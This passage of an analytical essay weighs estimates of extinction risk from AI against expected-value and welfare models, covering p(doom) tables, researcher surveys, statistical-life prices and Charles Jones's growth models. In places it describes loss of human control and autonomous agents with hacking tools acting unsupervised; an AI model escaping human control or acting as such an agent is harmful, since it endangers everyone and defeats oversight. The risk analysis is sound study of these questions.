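People in the field call their estimate of the risk "p(doom)", the probability of doom, but they define doom differently. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects many of the best-known figures, with the same caution about definitions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei's and Yoshua Bengio's estimates. Several higher estimates came after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. Irving (2026) gave one in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports another from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. The Jerusalem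 Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports Neel Nanda's.

| Who | Estimate | Chance of what | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.9% or 99.99%, depending on the source | "doom" | not stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | human extinction | three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
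| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | not stated |
| Yoshua Bengio (in 2023) | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | not stated |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | not stated |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years |
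| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | human extinction | not stated |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | less than 0.01% | "doom" | not stated |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about 10,000. Nearly everyone in the table gives a figure above 1 percent, but journalists and campaigners are more likely to repeat striking numbers, so the table doesn't show what a typical researcher thinks. Some of the people in the table also have little confidence in such estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks and usually says 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone giving such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

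Estimates of AI risk depend on which outcome they measure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 46 percent among estimates of extinction risk. But Christiano published that figure in 2023 as the chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Christiano put the chance of most humans dying in that period at 20 percent. The camp comparison is about death, so the 20 percent figure is the relevant one, though it includes outcomes in which some people survive.

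Time spans get lost just as easily. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's 10 percent sounds scientific but has no data behind it. The article correctly quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" but a few lines later misstates it as "by 2030", which more than doubles the implied yearly risk.

The risk from AI depends partly on what governments and companies do next, unlike the camp's death rate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competing AI developers, starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate that developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. In the model, the chance falls to 5.8 percent if all developers follow a common rule on speed. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. These results depend on the model's assumptions,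 but they show how two people who agree about the technology can give estimates of 75 percent and 6 percent because one expects a race and the other expects cooperation.

### What surveys add

Surveys avoid the bias towards famous people with striking views. The latest large survey of AI researchers with published estimates of the probability of extinction is from October 2023. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Of these, 2,778, or 15 percent, took part, and most were paid $50. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not released the results when it wrote its FAQ.

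Each participant answered one of three randomly assigned versions of the extinction question. In the general version, participants estimated how likely it was that future progress in AI would lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A second version added "within the next 100 years", and a third covered only disasters caused by human inability to control advanced AI. The median was 5 percent for the first two and 10 percent for the third. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean for the general version as 16.2 percent, from 1,321 answers. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures.

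The medians are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI might cause extinction, so the median for the third version should be no higher than the median for the first, but it is twice as high. Different people answered each version, but AI Impacts had assigned them at random, so the most likely explanation is that a specific danger is easier to picture and therefore seems more probable. The estimates are therefore only a rough guide, although both medians are well above 1 percent.

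A bigger worry is that the way people are asked to write small probabilities can change their answers. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5 percent. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts replies that nobody has yet repeated this result, and that a researcher who meant 0.0001 percent would round it to 0 or 1 percent, not 5. That is a fair defence of a 5 percent median, but not of a 1 percent figure. AI Impacts itself suspects that many of the survey's answers of 0 and 1 percent stood for tiny fractions of a percent.

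Estimates also depend on who is asked. The survey's participants who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, which suggests that the result did not come only from people unusually worried about AI. At a public event at Harvard University, where people had chosen to come and hear about the risk, the average answer to nearly the same question was 50.5 percent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among experts on the subject and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, people with an excellent record on ordinary political and economic questions. Months of paid debate barely brought the two groups closer. The camp's 1 percent lies between their medians, so whether someone accepts the second premise can depend on which group they trust.

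Other large surveys are less helpful than they look. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from a survey of more than 4,000 researchers that extinction was not their main concern about AI. But a researcher who worries most about misinformation may still put the chance of extinction at 5 percent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of "catastrophic outcomes" by 2030, but those outcomes included financial losses of over $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the survey's general question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10 percent, and they agreed far more closely than human researchers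 do. Since developers train these models on much the same text, including many of the estimates above, the models' agreement is hardly independent evidence.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Everything so far concerns people who think the risk is substantial. An expert report might instead argue that the risk is tiny, and readers then have to decide how far to trust the report. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a report gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the probability we want is

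P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*)

where P(*X*|*A*) is the probability of *X* given *A*. Suppose a report finds a one-in-a-billion risk, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk is 1 percent if it is. Then

P(*X*) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the report's own figure. If this catastrophe ever happened, the cause would almost certainly be a mistake in the report and not a one-in-a-billion piece of bad luck.

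A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if they all checked as carefully as the best ones do. An argument can fail because its background theory is wrong, its model leaves something out, or someone miscalculates. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. Ord and colleagues' main example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole. One physicist put the odds of such a disaster at less than 10<sup>−40</sup>, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number like that.

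The same reasoning applies to confident sceptics about AI. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that the risk is below 0.01 percent, is 95 percent sure the argument is right, and thinks the risk would be 10 percent if it were wrong. The sceptic's overall estimate should then be about 0.5 percent. To keep it below 0.01 percent, the sceptic would need to be at least 99.9 percent sure of the argument, which is very high confidence about machines that don't exist yet. Extremely high estimates fall for the same reason. If the argument for a 99.9 percent estimate has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case is only 10 percent, the estimate falls to about 91 percent.

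But the formula needs a risk estimate as an input. In the one-in-a-billion example, nearly all of the answer comes from assuming a 1 percent risk if the report is flawed, and that 1 percent is itself a subjective estimate for an event with no past cases. A critic who thought the catastrophe would be just as unlikely without the report would still get one in a billion. The remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the total risk falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 90 million. This works only if the arguments are independent, and two teams that rely on the same theory of how AI systems learn could easily make the same mistake.

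### Does "even if it is only 1 percent" avoid the problem?

People who add "even if it is only 1 percent" hope to avoid a dispute by choosing a figure low enough for the listener to accept. The listener may well accept it, because 1 percent sounds like "very unlikely". It is also the smallest whole percentage above zero, and many people who accept it may mean only that they can't rule the danger out. But they have accepted an estimate of 10,000 micromorts for every person alive, and they might have rejected an estimate of ten.

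People can also easily attach 1 percent to any frightening story. The American response to terrorism is the best-known warning. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reported that Vice President Dick Cheney had set a rule in November 2001 that if there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were a certainty. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised the rule in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). He agreed that a 1 percent chance of a terrible event deserves serious attention, but argued that it does not justify everything that a certainty would. Precautions can also kill people. A war to remove a 1 percent danger creates other dangers, some of them far more likely, and a government that treated them all as certainties would have to rule out both going to war and not going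 to war.

The camp comparison avoids Cheney's mistake about certainty, because a parent who refuses the camp knows that the child would probably come home safely but thinks a 99 percent chance is not good enough. Sunstein's point about precautions is harder to answer. A child who misses camp spends a safe summer at home, but giving up advanced AI would leave in place whatever dangers AI might have removed.

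We can't assign a 1 percent chance to every scenario for human extinction. If a hundred independent scenarios each had a 1 percent chance of happening this century, the chance of at least one happening would be about 63 percent. Anyone who assigns 1 percent to AI therefore needs a reason to consider it more likely than most other scenarios. The usual reasons are that many of the people who build AI expect it to become more capable than they are, and admit that they don't know how to control it when it does.

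Some sceptics deny that this adds up to a risk of extinction. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, argues that Hubinger's warning concerns one narrow kind of system, a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for its next step and carries out the answer. It runs for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. Newport, a computer scientist, does not believe that such programs can become superintelligent on their own, because language models are more limited and uneven than the companies suggest. A month later OpenAI published a collection of new mathematical results found by AI, which makes it harder to argue that these models' abilities have a low ceiling. Although Newport rejects the second premise of the camp comparison, he accepts something close to its conclusion. He wants companies to stop building these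 agents because they could do enormous harm without killing everyone.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what would kill everyone. He treats risk as a product of three things: a hazard, what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. If AI helps someone design a deadly virus, the hazard is the virus, which virologists understand better than AI researchers do. Someone might also have designed the same virus a little later without AI. This example is a good reason to spend more on public health, and it shows how much a single p(doom) figure leaves out. But AI would still add to the danger by making the virus available earlier or at lower cost. Benthall's approach also works less well when the hazard is an opponent that plans, because people can be nearly certain of losing to such an opponent without knowing how, as a beginner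 can be against a chess grandmaster.

Gowers gives no figure of his own. In early 2025, his main objection was that an AI would need to want things before it could want to kill us. By October 2026, he saw his earlier objections as first-layer arguments, the kind that occur to everyone immediately and that specialists answered long ago. He was still far too uncertain to press any particular view of the risk on his readers. He had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be. Someone can reasonably support research without settling on a number, but halting an industry without one is much harder to justify, and the camp comparison implies something closer to a halt.

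### Who has to prove what

If nobody can establish a number for the risk from advanced AI, a lot depends on who has the burden of proof. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends a rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Hospital emergency departments already follow this rule when they send many healthy people for heart tests, because missing one heart attack is much worse than a wasted test. Criminal courts lean the other way, towards acquittal, because convicting an innocent person is the error they most want to avoid. For AI, Price takes commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude guide and concludes that people who dismiss the danger need an exceptionally strong case.

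Price's rule is a guide to when we should take a risk seriously, not when we should give up a technology. Doctors test a patient with chest pain straight away, but they don't operate because of the pain alone. To argue for giving up a technology, a defender of the camp comparison needs the principle that Häggström applied to GPT-5, that developers must show the risk to be small before they release a system. Drug companies already have to satisfy a regulator that a medicine is safe enough to sell, and patients don't have to prove that it is dangerous. The principle also addresses the complaint that 1 percent is an invented number, because it makes developers, rather than critics, responsible for estimating the risk.

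Whether developers could meet that burden depends on how small the risk has to be, and Ord and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of the difficulty. Suppose the risk is 10 percent if a company's safety argument is flawed. To show that the total risk is below one in a million, the company would need an argument with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious flaw, a far lower rate than Ord and colleagues describe for published research. Demanding that much proof from a single argument is effectively a ban, and people who want a ban should defend it openly. If the total only had to be below 1 percent, the argument could have almost a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong. Careful engineers might meet that standard, and a company that could not would have trouble justifying its continued work.

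## What does an expected-value calculation say about a 1 percent risk?

Governments put a price on small risks of death when they decide whether a crash barrier or an air pollution rule is worth its cost. The same price gives a first estimate of what the camp would have to be worth to a family.

### The price of the camp

Economists call this price the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* defines it as the extra cost people would bear for safety improvements that together reduce the expected number of deaths by one. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which uses similar figures, explains that they measure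 what people will pay for small reductions in risk and don't put a price on any individual's life.

Most of the evidence comes from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay slightly more than otherwise similar safe jobs, and economists treat the difference as the price workers charge for the extra risk. The US Department of Transportation averaged nine studies of this kind to reach $9.1 million for 2012, and has since raised the figure in line with prices and incomes. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), last updated in March 2026, gives a current value of $14.2 million. One percent of that is $142,000, so a summer at the camp would have to be worth $142,000 more than a safe summer for the benefit to match the risk.

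In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued people under 18 at $26 million, twice the adult figure, which would raise the price of the camp to $260,000. The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In its notice in the Federal Register (2026), it objected that the doubling relied on only four studies, with participants such as parents in Milan and Orlando, and that a person's value would halve on their eighteenth birthday. American agencies now generally use one figure for all ages.

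These prices are reliable only for small risks. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (2026) gives one in 10,000 as a typical change in a person's yearly risk from a government policy, and the camp's risk is a hundred times that. The method assumes that people will pay twice as much to avoid twice the risk, but their money is limited. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk would have to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk, and many families don't have that much. The department warns against using a constant value for much larger risks.

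The correction can be large even below 1 percent. In *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic*, Newbold, Ashworth and colleagues (2023) modelled a disease that would kill 0.89 percent of the population if nobody tried to stop it. With a constant value of life, the best programme of regular testing had a net benefit of 73 percent of a year's GDP. When they let willingness to pay level off as the reduction in risk grew, the net benefit fell to 25 percent, and each death avoided was valued at almost a third less.

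For the camp, however, the error runs in the opposite direction. The camp is offering parents something in return for accepting a risk, and a family's savings don't limit what it can demand, as they would limit what it could pay to avoid one. The larger the risk, the more compensation people want for each additional micromort, until no sum is enough. So $142,000 is closer to a minimum. Most parents would surely refuse ten times as much, which suggests that they are not simply applying the price that workers put on their own safety.

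### Eighty million expected deaths

A 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as the Second World War caused. "Expected" means the average over many imaginary repetitions. In reality, either everybody would die or nobody would, and we can't tell from the calculation whether that makes the risk worse than 80 million separate deaths.

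Probabilities far below 1 percent still give large numbers of expected deaths. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, a shocking toll for a single commercial product. He takes this figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because it comes from multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss.

The totals are far larger if people not yet born count too. The best-known case for counting them is in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is larger, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because survivors of the first war could rebuild and their descendants might live on Earth for another billion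 years.

Häggström reports a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on this planet. In expected value, a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is equivalent to losing 10 billion lives, more than the present population, and a 1 percent chance is equivalent to losing 100 trillion. Bostrom's higher estimates, which assume that people settle other galaxies or run as software, are so large that even a probability of one in 10<sup>30</sup> can mean trillions of expected deaths. By this reasoning, even the minute risk of global disaster from crossing a street would be too great.

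Some philosophers reject the larger totals. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is good or bad only because of how it affects people who exist, so nobody is harmed by never being born, and the total stays at 80 million. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object on political grounds that counting future generations in full would require the present generation to accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, which no democratic government could adopt as policy. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only people alive now, already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Häggström has also come to see the argument from future people as unnecessary, since the danger to the living is reason enough to act.

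### Is 1 percent a tiny probability?

Distrust of expected-value calculations goes back to an argument by Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician. He held that even a small chance that God exists makes belief the best bet, because the reward is infinite. Bostrom turned the argument into a joke about a mugger who has forgotten his weapon, so he asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however low he puts the probability, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet.

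It is hard to find a general rule for refusing the mugger that doesn't cause problems elsewhere. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas proved that every theory has at least one of three defects. It may require giving up a guaranteed good, however large, for a tiny chance of something enormous. It may permit passing up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or its rankings may be inconsistent, so that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

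One response is to ignore any probability below some cutoff. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a danger that such men ignore. American agencies now use cutoffs such as one in a million when they regulate chemicals that cause cancer (Adler, *Why De Minimis?*, 2007).

A 1 percent risk is 100 times Buffon's cutoff and 10,000 times the regulators'. It is a little more than half the chance of drawing the ace of spades from a full deck. People insure their houses against much less likely events, and anyone who treated 1 percent as zero would have no objection to the camp. The camp comparison therefore doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. It also doesn't depend on counting future generations, because 80 million deaths are enough to support it.

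The objection still applies in two cases. Someone who thinks the true risk from AI is one in a billion can fairly complain if a campaigner multiplies it by 10<sup>16</sup> future people. And even if the total risk is 1 percent, a single person or a small country may be able to change it only by a minute amount. A donor who gives $1,000 to AI safety research may reduce the chance of extinction by one part in a trillion. That donor faces something like Pascal's problem, although a government that can stop or permit the whole gamble does not.

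### The break-even risk

The death toll covers only half of an expected-value calculation, because the gamble might also succeed. Let *V*<sub>0</sub> be the value of the world without the new technology and *V*<sub>1</sub> its value if the technology works, and count extinction as zero. If the probability of extinction is *p*, the expected value of going ahead is

(1 − *p*)*V*<sub>1</sub> + *p* × 0

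This is higher than *V*<sub>0</sub> when

*p* < 1 − *V*<sub>0</sub>/*V*<sub>1</sub>

Taking a risk below 50 percent raises expected value if success would make the world twice as good, and the threshold rises to 90 percent if success would make it ten times as good. Taking a 1 percent risk raises expected value if success would make the world just over 1 percent better, and most people who hope AI will cure cancer expect a larger improvement than that.

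If the alternative to the camp were an ordinary summer, the formula might allow a risk that a parent would refuse. The risk shortens a ten-year-old's life expectancy by a little over eight months, so the two months at camp would have to be worth more than ten ordinary months, and some children might say they were. But *V*<sub>0</sub> is the value of the best alternative, and the child could have nearly as good a summer at a camp where nobody dies. *V*<sub>0</sub> is therefore so close to *V*<sub>1</sub> that hardly any risk is worth taking.

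The formula also assumes that extinction has a value of zero. Someone who gives it a negative value, perhaps because of how people would die or because it would waste the sacrifices of earlier generations, should accept a lower risk than the formula gives.

### Growth against extinction

Estimating *V*<sub>1</sub> requires a theory of how much better life gets as people grow richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied the theory that economists use most often. He assumed that advanced AI would raise annual growth in consumption per person from the usual 2 percent to 10 percent, but that each year of using it would carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. He describes the risk figures as made up, and chose 10 percent growth to be generous about AI's benefits.

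To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and danger arrive at once, and the survivors stay at their new level of consumption forever. Society chooses only *T*, the number of years' worth of AI to use. This choice multiplies consumption by *e*<sup>0.1*T*</sup> and makes the chance of survival *e*<sup>−0.01*T*</sup>.

Each extra year of using AI brings 10 percent more consumption but a 1 percent chance of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. A 1 percent risk of losing it is equivalent to losing 6 percent of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10 percent gain, so society should start using AI. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the expected loss rises to 12 percent and society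 should never start.

As people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with additional consumption, and at some point the next year of AI is no longer worth the danger. When that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists write it as γ (gamma). With γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, without limit. With any higher γ there is a ceiling. At γ = 2, for instance, the formula is

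*u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*

where *c* = 1 is the average American's consumption today. Welfare is now 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7.

At a yearly risk of 1 percent, the best choices are as follows:

| Curvature (γ) | Years of AI growth | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

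With γ = 1, the optimal choice in the calculation therefore carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. This is hard to take as advice, but a small increase in the yearly risk, to 2 percent, reduces the optimal amount of AI to zero.

Poorer people should be more willing to take the gamble. If γ = 2 and someone consumes half the American average, a year of their life is worth 2.5 years of their consumption. A 2 percent yearly risk is then as bad for them as losing 5 percent of their consumption, so they would accept the gamble for 10 percent growth that an average American should turn down. Most of the world's population consumes less than half the American average. If the model is right, a rich country that refuses the gamble may be deciding for many people who would take it.

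### Longer lives

Jones's second model is closer to the camp, because the whole risk comes at once, on the day society adopts AI. It uses the break-even formula directly, and *V*<sub>0</sub> now includes ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. Jones also considers a "singularity", which in this model means that AI makes everyone infinitely rich immediately. Finally, he supposes that AI might halve the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The highest acceptable risks of extinction are:

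| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Infinite wealth adds little to welfare when γ is 2 or 3. At γ = 2, Americans already have 6 of a possible 7 units of welfare. If they would otherwise stay at today's standard of living forever, infinite wealth would justify an extinction risk of up to one in seven, or 14 percent. But ordinary growth would gradually bring them most of the same improvement, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent. At γ = 1 or below, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result that Jones finds unappealing.

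Longer lives have a much larger effect because their value has no ceiling. A year of life gained has the same value as a year of life lost, so society can trade one directly for the other. In this model, halving the death rate would justify a 25 percent risk even if nobody became richer. Bostrom's 2026 model, which compares superintelligence with risky surgery, also depends on gains in life expectancy.

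Jones also finds that caring more about the future doesn't always make people more cautious. With γ = 2 and infinite wealth, giving future years much more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent, as Parfit and Bostrom would expect. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 percent to 91 percent. Jones's calculation includes the extra years that future people would live if AI succeeded, while the calculations about 10<sup>16</sup> future people include only what extinction would destroy. The 91 percent depends partly on the assumption that birth rates stay the same, so that longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, Jones gets 50 percent.

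A more serious weakness is that the second model compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. If ordinary medical research could eventually double life expectancy, or if society could build the same AI more safely twenty years later, *V*<sub>0</sub> would include much of the benefit too, and the acceptable risk would fall sharply. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety work is still reducing the danger.

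### How long to wait

A simple calculation shows how much risk is still worth taking when waiting is possible. Suppose other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, have a probability *r* of wiping out humanity each year. A safe superintelligence would end those dangers permanently, and an unsafe one would kill everyone. The chance *p* that a superintelligence would be unsafe falls by a fraction *k* each year as researchers learn more.

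Waiting another year improves the chance of success by about *kp*. It also exposes humanity to the other dangers for a year, which costs *r*(1 − *p*), because dying early matters only if the superintelligence would have been safe. The best moment to go ahead is when the two are equal:

*p* = *r*/(*r* + *k*)

If the other dangers amount to 0.1 percent a year and the risk from AI falls by 10 percent a year, the answer is 0.99 percent, which happens to be almost exactly the camp's figure. Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* imply that the dangers other than AI amount to about 0.08 percent a year, which lowers the answer to about 0.8 percent. If they amount to 1 percent a year, the answer is 9 percent.

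People who care mainly about their own survival would use a different *r*. A ruler with a 1 percent chance of dying each year, whether in a war or from old age, would go ahead at a 9 percent risk, even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk was below 1 percent.

The calculation treats every successful future as equally good, so it leaves out the benefit of becoming rich sooner. It also assumes that AI gets safer simply because time passes. If researchers learn how to control powerful systems mainly by building them, a long pause could reduce *k* to almost zero, and waiting would have little point.

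### Paying to make the gamble safer

Even if a gamble is worth taking, it may be worth paying to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be built. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

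The main version of the model has a one-time 1 percent risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If society also cares about one future generation the size of the present population, the figure rises to 29.5 percent.

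Nobody knows how effective the spending would be, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including extinction risks between zero and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, usually because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now."

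*The A.I. Dilemma* often supports accepting risks above 1 percent, which is compatible with spending a fortune to reduce a 1 percent risk. A patient can agree to an operation with a 1 percent death rate and still pay a great deal for a better surgeon. The weakest part of the spending model is its assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk, for which there is no evidence. AI safety is also such a small field that it would struggle to usefully spend even 1 percent of American GDP, which is more than $310 billion a year.

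### Why the answers are so far apart

Jones's acceptable risks range from below 1 percent to above 90 percent because they depend on the ratio of *V*<sub>0</sub> to *V*<sub>1</sub>, and people can reasonably disagree about both values. Someone who thinks life in rich countries is already about as good as it can be, and that medicine will keep improving without AI, will put *V*<sub>1</sub> barely above *V*<sub>0</sub> and accept almost no risk. Someone who expects AI to double the human lifespan, and doubts that anything else will, may accept 25 percent.

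Evidence settles only part of this. The wage studies show what a year of life is worth to Americans at today's incomes, but Jones sets up his models so that every value of γ fits that figure. The models differ in what they imply about life at 55 times today's consumption, an average no country has ever reached. How much to care about people who don't exist yet is an ethical question that wage studies can't answer.

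A one-time risk of 1 percent is nonetheless below nearly all of the maximum acceptable risks that Jones gives for his second model. The lowest, for γ = 3 with great weight on the future and no gain in lifespan, is 0.9 percent. Smaller benefits would also be enough to justify a 1 percent risk of extinction. Under Jones's equation with γ = 2, AI would have to permanently raise growth from 2 percent a year to about 2.6 percent. With γ = 3, growth would have to reach about 3.9 percent.

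The camp comparison therefore does not follow from expected value alone. A 1 percent risk that would be absurd to accept for a summer's fun can pass the test when the benefit is a permanently richer world. The test is much harder to pass at the probabilities that many AI researchers give. At 10 percent, the gamble fails in Jones's main results whenever γ is 2 or 3, even for infinite wealth, unless AI also makes people live much longer.

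### Giving more weight to the worst outcome

Many people think expected value takes bad outcomes too lightly, and a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais suggests why. He asked people to choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million, but most of them also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89 percent chance of $1 million removed from each option, so no way of valuing the money makes both choices maximise expected utility. People seem to give the 1 percent chance of nothing more weight when the alternative is certain.

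The philosopher Lara Buchak defended such choices as rational in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In Buchak's theory, people start from the worst outcome and then add the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability. A cautious person gives good outcomes less weight than their probability. If the worst outcome is extinction, with a value of zero, the gamble is worth

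*r*(1 − *p*) × *V*<sub>1</sub>

where *r* is the person's attitude to risk. Expected value is the special case in which *r*(1 − *p*) is simply 1 − *p*. A common example of a cautious attitude squares the probability, and the gamble is then worth taking if

*p* < 1 − √(*V*<sub>0</sub>/*V*<sub>1</sub>)

For small risks, this roughly halves the acceptable level. A world twice as good would justify a risk of 29 percent instead of 50. Jones's 4.9 percent for fast growth at γ = 2 falls to 2.5 percent, and his 1.9 percent at γ = 3 falls to just below 1 percent. A moderately cautious person could therefore reject a 1 percent risk that is acceptable on expected value, but only if the benefits were modest. Only someone far more cautious would reject that risk in exchange for a doubled lifespan.

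Buchak has also argued that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. This fits the way parents behave, and might justify holding a government to a stricter standard than a mountaineer. Critics reply that Buchak's theory can lead people to make a plan and then abandon it halfway without learning anything unexpected. The theory also adds another number for people to argue about, because it doesn't specify how cautious a society should be.

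Caution doesn't always favour survival, either. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew points out that if the worst possible future is one of endless suffering, a sufficiently cautious person might prefer extinction. And caution makes no difference if the only benefit of AI is protection from other causes of extinction. Building AI and not building it then have the same best and worst outcomes, so any sensible person picks whichever is less likely to end in extinction. Scott Aaronson's main reason for accepting a 2 percent risk, that AI might save humanity from something else, therefore holds however cautious a person is, provided the other dangers add up to more than 2 percent.

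## What changes when one risk falls on everyone at once?

An expected-value calculation that counts only lives gives the same result for the certain death of 1 percent of people as for a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. The camp comparison moves from a risk to one child to a risk that everyone shares, so it matters whether counting only lives leaves something out.

### Three camps with the same risk

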